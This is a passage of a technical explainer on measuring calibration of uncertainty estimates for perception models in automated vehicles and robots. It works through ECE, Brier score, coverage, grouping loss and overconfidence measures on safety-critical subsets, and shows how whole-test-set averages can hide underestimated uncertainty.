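# Measuring the calibration of uncertainty estimates on safety-critical subsets of perception data

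## What does calibrated uncertainty mean in a perception system?

A perception model, today almost always a trained neural network, turns data from cameras, radar or laser scanners into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, which objects are on it and how far away they are. Automated vehicles and mobile robots depend on such models. The description can always be wrong, so many models attach an uncertainty to each output. Calibration is how closely that uncertainty matches the errors that occur. Engineers usually measure it as an average over a whole test set, which is recorded data, not used in training, for which the correct answers are known. They can also measure it on a safety-critical subset, the part of the test set where a perception error could lead to harm, such as pedestrians close to the vehicle's path.

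### Outputs and their uncertainty

An object detector gives each object it finds a box and a class. The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) output a class, a centre position in three dimensions, a size and an orientation for each object. A segmentation model instead assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that an object detector's output carries no uncertainty for the areas where the detector found nothing. A pedestrian the detector missed therefore gets no confidence score.

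For a class label, the uncertainty takes the form of a confidence, the probability the model gives that its output is correct. The network computes a raw score $a_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$v_c = \frac{\exp(a_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(a_k)}$$

The largest softmax output usually serves as the confidence, but nothing in the softmax formula makes it match how often the model is right. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) traces the usual mismatch to the training labels, which put all the probability on the correct class and so push the network towards values near one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that softmax also assumes a fixed list of classes, while a vehicle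 on an open road will meet things that are not on it.

For a quantity such as a distance, the model can predict a standard deviation $\sigma$ alongside its estimate. Beemelmanns and colleagues train their detector to do this with a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small. For one coordinate with estimate $\hat{x}$ and true value $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(\hat{x} - x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

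The first term is large when $\sigma$ is small and the error is large, and the second grows with $\sigma$ regardless of the error. Over many similar objects, the total is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared error, so the trained network outputs the typical size of its errors, at least on data like the training data.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. The first is noise and missing information in the data, such as when a pedestrian is half hidden by a van, which no improvement to the model will remove. The second is the model's lack of knowledge, for instance after training on too few examples of wheelchair users, which more data or a better model can reduce.

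Other parts of the vehicle compute with these numbers. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, often with a Kalman filter, which blends the object's predicted position with the position the detector reports. *CANMOT* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every detection enters the filter with a covariance, the multi-dimensional version of a variance. In one dimension, if the predicted position has variance $P$ and the detection has variance $R$, the detection gets the weight $P/(P+R)$. Suppose both variances are really 1 square metre. The correct weight is then 0.5, but if the detector reports a variance of 0.04, the detection gets a weight of 0.96 and the track jumps almost all the way to the noisy detection. Many trackers use one fixed $R$ for every detection; *Deep LG-Track* (2025) adjusts it with the detection's confidence, which makes calibration matter more.

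Planners use uncertainty to decide how much room to leave. The planner in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) surrounds each nearby vehicle's predicted position with an ellipse that should contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles and stays outside the enlarged ellipse. Halving the predicted standard deviation halves the ellipse's length and width before enlargement, whether or not the prediction is more accurate.

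The remaining use of uncertainty is to trigger a fallback, in which a system can restrict its own functions when uncertainty is high. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare this to the run-time diagnostics that catch random hardware faults, where another component reacts once a value passes a threshold. They conclude that if only the threshold matters, engineers can ignore what the value means and count how many faults it catches, which weakens the case for calibration. This seems right for a pure alarm, but it does not apply to a tracker or a planner, which uses the value directly in its calculations.

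### Measuring the calibration of confidences

Suppose a model makes 100 detections, each with a confidence of 80%. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident, meaning it underestimates its uncertainty. If 95 are correct, it is underconfident.

Calibration in this sense is a property of groups of outputs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a single output with a confidence of 0.7. The gap between confidence and outcome is 0.3 if the output is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so it is never zero.

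The reliability diagram is the standard way to visualize calibration. It groups a model's outputs into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy (the share of correct outputs) on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

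The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. With $N$ outputs in $B$ bins, and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the accuracy in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the mean confidence. Say a model produces 1,000 detections. In one bin there are 600, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.85; the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

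The model in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and the absolute value treats both alike, which can mislead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared several generations of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. ConvNeXt looks much worse by ECE, but it was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its confidences implied. The other newer networks in the comparison were also underconfident on familiar images, which reverses the older finding that neural networks are usually overconfident.

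A low ECE is also cheap to get. If 60% of the examples belong to one class, a model that ignores its input and always gives that class 60% has an ECE of about zero, as Lane points out, and it is useless. For this reason researchers often report two other scores next to the ECE. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a candidate object is a pedestrian, let $c_i$ be the probability the model gives to "yes", and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference:

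$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses logarithms:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Lower Brier scores and NLLs are better, but each score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For example, if half of a set of candidates are pedestrians, one model might give every candidate a 50% probability of being a pedestrian. Another might give half of the candidates 80% and the other half 20%, with pedestrians making up exactly 80% and 20% of those groups. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.69, while the second has a Brier score of 0.16 and an NLL of 0.50. The second model scores better only because it separates pedestrians from other candidates better, so a fall in either score does not by itself show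 that calibration has improved.

The NLL penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. One wrong answer can add at most 1 to the Brier sum. In the NLL, a wrong answer given with 80% confidence adds 1.6 and one given with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9, with no upper limit. The NLL therefore suits applications where confident mistakes are the ones that hurt people, but Lane warns that a few wrongly labelled examples can dominate the result.

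### Coverage

Positions and sizes need a different check, because an estimated distance is never exactly right. The usual check is coverage, the share of cases in which a predicted interval or set contains the true value. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time should do so in about 90 of 100 cases.

Suppose a detector places a pedestrian 12 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval extends 0.82 metres to either side. But if the errors on such pedestrians actually have a standard deviation of 1 metre, these intervals contain the true position only about 59% of the time. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare the intended and observed coverage at many levels between 0 and 100% and measure the area between the two curves, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary level.

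As with the ECE, a model can reach the target coverage and still be useless. An interval from 0 to 100 metres would contain the distance to nearly every pedestrian. Gawlikowski and colleagues therefore list mean interval width as a companion measure.

### Why the direction matters

Underestimated uncertainty is usually the more dangerous error. The planner leaves too little room, the tracker gives a bad detection too much weight, the fallback does not activate, and nothing in the system indicates a problem. Overestimated uncertainty mostly reduces performance through needless braking, detours and false alarms. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes both errors in robots, where underestimation leads to collisions on plans that looked safe and overestimation leads to a failure to make progress.

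Simulations partly support this. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) sent a simulated robot down a corridor full of walking people and deliberately misstated the uncertainty in the robot's position and in the pedestrians' predicted movements. In the most crowded setting, when the pedestrian predictions were overconfident, the planner's estimated collision risk averaged below 0.1%, but the robot spent about 5% of the time steps within contact distance of a person.

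In the same experiment, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs when the pedestrian uncertainty was inflated and the estimate of the robot's own position was still overconfident, compared with 88% when both estimates were overconfident. The more cautious robot was also slower, taking 57 seconds per run instead of 47.

When Serfling and colleagues inflated both uncertainties at once, the success rate dropped to 67%, and the robot drove faster. They call this effect probability dilution. The planner spread the possible positions so widely that the collision risk at any one place looked small, and its average predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%. Inflating every uncertainty to be safe therefore does not replace calibration, at least with a planner of this kind.

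Evidence from simulated road traffic is weaker. Shah and colleagues multiplied the covariances of one motion predictor by factors from a quarter to five. At a quarter, the share of the expert driver's route that the vehicle covered rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and the average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Both changes would be expected if smaller uncertainties make a planner less cautious. But the standard errors on those times are 0.84 and 0.68 seconds, and enlarging the covariances also shortened the time to collision. These figures therefore don't establish a trade-off between progress and safety, though one is plausible.

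### The complaint about whole-test-set figures

All the measures above are averages, usually taken over the whole test set. Gawlikowski and colleagues objected to this in 2021, when they listed the reasons why uncertainty estimates were so little used in safety-critical applications. They wrote that relying on whole-test-set measures such as the ECE can bias the assessment of single samples or small groups towards the performance on the rest. They also noted that a large class can hide bad calibration on a small one.

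In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch raised the same objection for driving and applied it to performance measures in general. Test sets contain mostly ordinary cases, and an average gives a distant object as much weight as one just in front of the car.

The remedy Gawlikowski and colleagues hoped for was a way to evaluate individual predictions. Calibration cannot be measured on a single output at 0.7, because that output is either right or wrong and has no frequency to compare with its confidence. A group of similar cases does have a frequency, and it can still be small enough for its errors to show, so it is useful to compute the same measures on part of the data.

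## Why can a good average hide underestimated uncertainty?

Suppose a detector makes 10,000 detections on a test set, each with a confidence of 0.90. Of these, 9,800 are ordinary, such as parked cars and distant traffic, and 91% of them are correct. The other 200 are critical because the objects are close to the vehicle's path, and only 60% of them are correct. In total 9,038 detections are correct, an accuracy of 0.904, so the ECE of the whole test set is 0.004. For the critical detections alone, it is 0.30.

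### Dilution and cancellation

The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows how this happens. It is positive when a model is overconfident. Here it is +0.30 for the critical detections and −0.01 for the ordinary ones. The pooled gap, computed over all detections together, is the average of the two weighted by size:

$$0.98 \times (-0.01) + 0.02 \times 0.30 = -0.0098 + 0.0060 = -0.0038$$

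Dilution explains part of the effect. The critical detections make up 2% of the total, so their gap of 0.30 adds only 0.006 to the sum. Even if all of them were wrong at a confidence of 1, they would add only 0.02.

Dilution is more severe when a model labels pixels. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 high covers about 0.06% of a two-megapixel image. If a segmentation model labels all those pixels as road with 99% confidence, the mistake adds at most 0.0006 to the ECE of that image. Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, make this argument about driving scenes, where road and sky pixels outnumber pedestrian and bicycle pixels. They also argue, without measuring it, that calibrating over a whole dataset averages out the effects of local conditions such as fog and glare.

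The rest of the effect comes from cancellation, because overconfidence on the critical detections offsets underconfidence on the ordinary ones. This can give a more dangerous model a lower ECE. If 90% of the critical detections had been correct, as their confidence implied, the ECE would have been 0.0098, more than twice its actual value. If only 82 of the 200 had been correct, it would have been exactly zero.

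The gap of 0.30 is completely hidden if the ordinary detections are right just 0.6 percentage points more often than their confidence implies. Such slight underconfidence is plausible, given that Hekler and colleagues measured underconfidence in newer image classifiers.

Other measures computed over the whole test set also miss the problem. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is also 0.004 because all the detections share one bin. When every confidence is the same, the Brier score and the NLL depend only on how many detections are correct, not on which ones.

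Errors at different confidences within one bin can also cancel. *Calibrate*, a 2022 paper on an interactive tool for reliability diagrams by Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, lists this among the diagram's known faults, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) repeats the warning. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a small example in which a bin holds confidences of 0.35 and 0.65, and the true frequency is 0.5 for both. The bin's gap is zero although each confidence is off by 0.15. Narrower bins would fix this, but they would not help with the 10,000 detections above, which all have the same confidence. The evaluator has to separate those by something other than confidence.

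### An inequality for the ECE

The pooled ECE can never exceed the size-weighted average of the subset ECEs, provided that the subsets do not overlap, together make up the test set and all use the same fixed bins. Let subset $g$ have $N_g$ outputs, with $n_{b,g}$ of them in bin $b$ and a signed gap of $d_{b,g}$ there. In each bin, the total of the confidences minus the number of correct outputs is the sum of the same quantity over the subsets, so the pooled gap $d_b$ satisfies $n_b d_b = \sum_g n_{b,g} d_{b,g}$. Then

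$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_g n_{b,g}\, d_{b,g}\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \sum_g n_{b,g}\,|d_{b,g}| = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\mathrm{ECE}_g$$

The middle step holds because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal when no bin contains subsets with gaps of opposite sign, so the difference between them measures cancellation. In the example, the left side is 0.0038 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0158. The right side is still diluted, since 0.0158 is far below the critical detections' ECE of 0.30. An evaluator who wants to know how well calibrated the critical detections are has to report their ECE separately.

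Some software doesn't meet the condition about bins, because it chooses bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of outputs. Each subset then gets its own edges, and the inequality can fail.

Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, proved a version of this result without confidence bins, for fairness between city neighbourhoods. They also proved that dividing the neighbourhoods further never lowers the weighted average, even if the division is meaningless. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated set of detections at 0.90 confidence is split into single detections. The nine in ten that are correct each have a gap of 0.10, and the one in ten that is wrong has a gap of 0.90, so the average is 0.18. A weighted average that rises as the subsets get smaller is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

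A low pooled ECE puts no useful upper limit on the ECE of each subset, because gaps of opposite sign cancel. Two subsets of equal size with gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 in the same bin have a pooled ECE of zero, and so do two with gaps of +0.40 and −0.40. A pooled ECE of 0.08, however, means that at least one subset has an ECE of 0.08 or more.

The pooled ECE can also rise when both subsets improve. If the gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 shrink to +0.05 and 0, both subsets are better calibrated, but the pooled ECE rises from 0 to 0.025. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) report a similar result in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, for models that label street scenes. They sorted images into clusters and corrected the confidences in each cluster separately. The pooled ECE did not fall steadily as they added clusters, even on the images used to fit the corrections, which rules out overfitting as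 the cause. They attribute the result to the lack of a converse and prove that this can happen, but not that it caused their result.

### An acoustic pedestrian detector

Cancellation on this scale also occurs in real data. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide, for each second of a sound recording, whether a pedestrian was within six metres of the microphone. The recordings came from five outdoor sessions in areas closed to vehicles, and a vision model running on synchronised video supplied the labels. Only 8.5% of the seconds contained a pedestrian. The baseline model learned from these labels alone, while a second model also learned to imitate the outputs of a video model (knowledge distillation). For each test, the researchers held out one session and trained on the other four.

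The standard ECE was only 0.076 for the baseline and 0.073 for the distilled model, even though just 18% or so of the "pedestrian" outputs were correct. With two classes, the confidence in the chosen class is at least 0.5, so these outputs were overconfident by at least 0.32. The "no pedestrian" outputs were underconfident. The baseline's recall (the share of pedestrian seconds it caught) was 82%, which implies that about 97% of its "no pedestrian" outputs were correct. The ECE bins outputs by confidence, regardless of the chosen class, so both kinds of output fell into the same bins and their errors offset each other.

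Dilution explains little of this, because the baseline output "pedestrian" for 40% of the seconds. Those outputs alone contribute at least 0.40 × 0.32 ≈ 0.13 to the right side of the inequality, well above the pooled value of 0.076.

Kim and colleagues also computed the ECE by sorting the seconds by the predicted probability of a pedestrian and comparing that probability with how often one was present. This ECE was 0.366 for the baseline and 0.316 for the distilled model. The baseline's average predicted probability was 0.45, about five times the true rate, and distillation reduced it to 0.40. The standard ECE therefore hid a large error and most of the improvement. The overestimate probably comes from training, where the researchers showed the model seconds with pedestrians about as often as seconds without them to make up for the rarity of pedestrians.

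This example is mild in safety terms because overconfident "pedestrian" outputs lead to false alarms, while the "no pedestrian" outputs, which could get someone hurt, erred towards caution on average. The data also come from a single campus, with one training run per model and test session. But the standard ECE would look just as good if the signs were reversed and the "no pedestrian" outputs were overconfident on average.

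*Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a low-stakes task. Calibration differed substantially between datasets and between species, and pooling the datasets could mask systematic errors.

### Predicted distances and sizes

For a distance or a size, the counterpart of the signed gap is the normalised residual, the prediction error divided by the standard deviation the model predicted:

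$$z_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}$$

If the predicted standard deviations are right, the mean of $z_i^2$ is about 1. A larger mean shows underestimated uncertainty.

Suppose that in a critical 2% of cases the errors are typically three times the predicted standard deviation. The mean of $z_i^2$ there is 9, so these cases add 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 to the overall mean. If the other 98% average 0.84, the overall mean is 1. The predicted standard deviations are then about 9% too large on ordinary cases, which hardly anyone would notice.

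Coverage can be just as misleading. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model's 90% intervals contain the true value in about 93% of ordinary cases but only 42% of critical ones. The overall coverage is 92%, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would conclude the intervals were slightly too wide.

Because the mean squared residual squares each error, extreme underestimation of uncertainty in a rare subset is easier to detect than moderate underestimation. If errors are ten times the predicted standard deviation in 2% of cases, those cases alone add 2 to the mean, and overestimating uncertainty in the other cases cannot bring it back to 1.

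Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, shows this kind of compensation in chemistry. A model's energy predictions for 13,885 molecules had a mean squared normalised residual of 0.96. When Pernot plotted the residuals against molecular mass, the uncertainties appeared too large for molecules lighter than the main group and slightly too small for heavier ones. The deviations were modest, and Pernot judged calibration rather good where the data were dense and worse at the margins. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) makes the same objection to averages for regression in general and specifically mentions rare and critical cases.

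Pernot separates two properties that a good average does not guarantee. Consistency means that the residuals are as large as predicted at every level of predicted uncertainty, and adaptivity means that they are as large as predicted for every kind of input. The usual diagrams test only consistency, because they sort cases by predicted uncertainty. If a model predicts the same standard deviations for wet and dry roads, for example, it can pass that test and still underestimate its uncertainty on wet roads.

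### Grouping loss

A reliability diagram cannot show grouping loss, the part of the error that arises when a model gives the same confidence to inputs whose true probabilities differ. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a test that assigns a 60% probability of cancer to a group of patients, 60% of whom have it. The test is calibrated, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do.

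Let $Y$ be the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), $S$ the confidence in "yes", and $Q$ be the true probability of "yes" given everything in the input. Let $C$ be the average of $Q$ over all inputs that get the same confidence, which is the height of an ideal reliability diagram at that confidence. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

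The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over all confidences. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates it with a model that always outputs 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the rest. The calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The paper also shows that the usual corrections don't reduce the grouping loss, because replacing each confidence with another value treats all inputs with the same confidence alike.

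Grouping loss is hard to estimate because a test set normally contains each input only once, with one outcome but not its true probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux sort the outputs into confidence bins, then divide each bin into regions of similar inputs. They find the regions with a decision tree, which splits data by a series of yes-or-no tests on the values in the network's last layer before the output. They compute each region's accuracy on data not used to build the tree. If a bin with an accuracy of 0.7 splits into two regions of equal size with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance between them is 0.01.

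This procedure gives a lower bound, since true probabilities can also vary inside a region. Two effects inflate the estimated variance. Accuracies in small regions differ by chance, and a wide bin mixes outputs with different confidences. The researchers estimate both effects and subtract them.

In 2022 they applied this to 15 image classifiers of the time, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on the standard test photographs. But most of the networks had a substantial amount on 30,000 pictures that showed the same kinds of object in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami, and results on artificially corrupted photographs were similar. After correction, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had a calibration loss of 0.000 on the unusual pictures but a grouping loss of at least 0.039. Grouping loss is a variance, and this one corresponds to a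 standard deviation of about 0.20, so the true chance of being right typically differed from the corrected confidence by about 20 percentage points.

On the corrupted photographs, the networks had more grouping loss when every image had artificial snow than when the images had a mixture of 19 corruptions. The researchers suspect that errors from different corruptions offset each other in the mixture. If so, networks could look better calibrated on a test set that mixes many kinds of bad weather than on a test set with any one kind.

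Whether grouping loss does harm depends on the decision. Suppose a vehicle slows down for any object with at least a 10% probability of being a pedestrian, and the detector gives a large group of objects a calibrated probability of 5%. One in ten of these objects is a half-hidden figure with a true probability of 32%, and the others have a true probability of 2%. The vehicle slows for none of them. Lowering the threshold to 5% makes it slow for all of them, and no threshold makes it slow only for the half-hidden figures. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that grouping loss can cause harm of this kind that no adjustment of the threshold removes. If all the true probabilities had been below 10%, not slowing would have been the right decision for every object, and the grouping loss would have done no harm.

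Grouping loss is also an average, so dilution affects it too. In the example of 10,000 detections, the true probabilities of being correct are 0.91 and 0.60, so their variance is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.31² ≈ 0.002. This is about a twentieth of the figure for ConvNeXt Tiny, even though the critical detections are overconfident by 30 percentage points. The estimator's decision tree might isolate those detections, but it selects regions by differences in accuracy, regardless of whether an error there could injure anyone.

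## How is calibration computed on a subset?

Calibration on a subset uses the same formulas as calibration on a whole test set, but every count and average covers the subset's members alone. An evaluator goes through these steps:

1. State the membership rule, for example "detections less than 20 metres ahead and within 2 metres of the planned path". The rule has to work for wrong detections as well as correct ones.
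2. Keep the outputs that meet the rule and set the others aside as the complement.
3. Sort the members into confidence bins.
4. In each bin, subtract the members' accuracy from their mean confidence.
5. Average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its number of members.
6. Do the same for the complement and report both results, with the number of outputs behind each.

For a subset $g$ with $N_g$ outputs, of which $n_{b,g}$ fall in bin $b$, the result is

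$$\mathrm{ECE}_g = \sum_{b} \frac{n_{b,g}}{N_g}\,|d_{b,g}|, \qquad d_{b,g} = \mathrm{conf}_{b,g} - \mathrm{acc}_{b,g}$$

Suppose 200 of a detector's outputs meet the rule:

| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of subset | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | +0.16 | 0.50 | 0.080 |

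The subset ECE is 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.080 = 0.135. Every gap is positive, so all of it is overconfidence.

The complement shows whether the problem is specific to the subset. Suppose it has 9,800 detections, 800 at confidence 0.5, 1,000 at 0.7 and 8,000 at 0.9, and accuracy in each bin is 0.01 higher than confidence. Its ECE is 0.010, so the overconfidence is confined to the critical detections. If the complement's ECE were also about 0.13, with positive gaps, the detector would be overconfident everywhere. The whole test set, whose ECE here is 0.007, is a poorer comparison because it contains the subset.

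The weights in step 5 have to come from the subset. Most ordinary detections in this example have a confidence of 0.9, so weighting the subset's gaps by the whole test set's counts would give 0.150 instead of 0.135. The mean confidence in step 4 also has to come from the subset's members. Lane advises against plotting a bin at its centre, since the outputs may not be spread evenly across it. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, critical detections might average 0.82 and ordinary ones 0.88. Using the centre, 0.85, for both would add 0.03 to one gap and take 0.03 from the other.

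The number of cases in each subset belongs in the report because it can differ enormously between subsets. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates a detector's performance separately for each driving situation, had 4,242 cases for clear days and 22 for foggy dawns.

### Refitting the bins

Suppose software refits the bin edges so that the 200 detections fall into two equally filled bins. The lower bin then combines the detections with confidences of 0.5 and 0.7. The ECE is still 0.135, because merging bins doesn't change it when all the gaps have the same sign.

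Refitting the bins does change the ECE when it merges an overconfident bin with an underconfident one. Suppose 24 of the 40 detections at 0.5 had been correct instead of 18. That bin would be underconfident by 0.10, and the ECE with the original three bins would be 0.145. With two refitted bins, the lower one has a mean confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.57, and the ECE for the same detector outputs falls to 0.105.

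It is safer to choose the bin edges once and use them for both the subset and the complement, which the inequality for the ECE also requires. Some bins may then contain few members of a small subset.

### Signed and one-sided gaps

Dropping the absolute value gives the signed gap of the subset:

$$\mathrm{SG}_g = \sum_b \frac{n_{b,g}}{N_g}\,d_{b,g}$$

This sum does not depend on the bins and equals mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is 0.760 − 0.625 = +0.135. Weighted by size, the subset contributes +0.0027 to the pooled gap and the complement contributes −0.0098, for a total of −0.0071.

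*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends plotting these contributions as a bar chart. For its model, which is not a perception model, the pooled gap was only +0.027 because negative contributions partly cancelled positive ones as large as +0.057.

A signed gap near zero can also occur when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within the subset, so *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests using the signed measure alongside the ECE. That paper subtracts confidence from accuracy, so its positive values mean underconfidence.

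A one-sided version counts only overconfidence:

$$\mathrm{OC}_g = \sum_b \frac{n_{b,g}}{N_g}\,\max(d_{b,g},\,0)$$

The ECE is the sum of the overconfidence and underconfidence parts, and the signed gap is the overconfidence part minus the underconfidence part. The overconfidence part is therefore $\mathrm{OC}_g = (\mathrm{ECE}_g + \mathrm{SG}_g)/2$, which can be computed when a paper reports only the ECE and the signed gap, as long as both refer to the same outputs. In the variant with 24 correct detections at 0.5, the ECE is 0.145 and the signed gap is 0.105, so the overconfidence part is 0.125 and the underconfidence part is 0.020.

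Earlier papers used one-sided measures too. *On Mixup Training* (2019) defined an "overconfidence error" for high-risk applications that also multiplies each positive gap by the bin's mean confidence. Because of this extra factor, its values are not comparable with an ECE. The overconfidence error on the 200 detections is 0.109. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) used only the part of the Brier score's calibration component that comes from underestimated error rates, because that part matters most for safety functions.

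### Newer measures of overconfidence

The gaps at 0.7 and 0.9 in the example are almost equal, but the error rate exceeds the implied rate by a larger factor at 0.9. A confidence of 0.7 implies that 30% of detections are wrong, but 45% are, which is 1.5 times as many. A confidence of 0.9 implies that 10% are wrong, but 26% are, which is 2.6 times as many.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, build a measure on this ratio, the Calibrated Size Ratio:

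$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of output $i$. A calibrated model has a ratio of about 1, and a higher value points to overconfidence. The 200 detections give (22/0.5 + 27/0.3 + 26/0.1)/200 = 1.97. The paper also derives how much the ratio varies by chance for a calibrated model. With these confidences the standard deviation is 0.16, so 1.97 is almost six standard deviations too high, if the detections are independent.

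Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that the ECE can be smaller than $1/N$ while their ratio is arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a model gives 999 correct outputs a confidence of 0.999 and one wrong output a confidence of 0.999999. The ECE is about 0.000001, but the ratio is 1,000, because outputs with a confidence of 0.999999 should be wrong only once in a million times.

Because the ratio is this sensitive, one wrong label on a very confident output can produce the same result. The ratio is also undefined if any output has a confidence of exactly 1. Since it is an average over outputs, underconfidence in one bin can offset overconfidence in another, so it does not replace the one-sided gap.

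In the published version of *An Entropic Metric*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues borrow from target tracking, where engineers regard overconfidence as much worse than underconfidence. For yes-or-no outputs, their Entropic Calibration Difference is

$$\mathrm{ECD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)\,\log\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

with $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If "yes" stands for "this detection is correct", the measure is a signed gap with a weight that grows with confidence. The weight is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.85 at 0.7 and 2.20 at 0.9, and the 200 detections score +0.21. The paper presents the measure as penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence. That holds for single outputs, since a wrong one at 0.9 adds 1.98 to the sum and a correct one takes away only 0.22. But at any given confidence, a gap of +0.1 and a gap of −0.1 in equally large groups still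 cancel exactly.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids both bins and cancellation. The method fits a correction to part of the data and uses it only to decide whether each output's confidence in the remaining part is too high or too low. The overconfidence part is the sum of confidence minus outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) over the outputs judged too high, divided by the number of all outputs. The underconfidence part is computed the same way from the outputs judged too low, with the signs reversed. Wrong judgements can only lower the estimate on average, so the method tends to understate miscalibration. By contrast, chance variation inflates the ordinary ECE and makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

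Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. They generated new labels from a known calibration curve so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the variants of the new method. But an ordinary ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate overall as default V-ECE. The test sets had at least 915 examples, so the results don't show how the method behaves on a subset of 200.

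### Distances and sizes

For a predicted distance or size, the evaluator computes the measures from the members' normalised residuals $z_i$. For an interval with intended coverage $\tau$ and normally distributed errors, the coverage on the subset is

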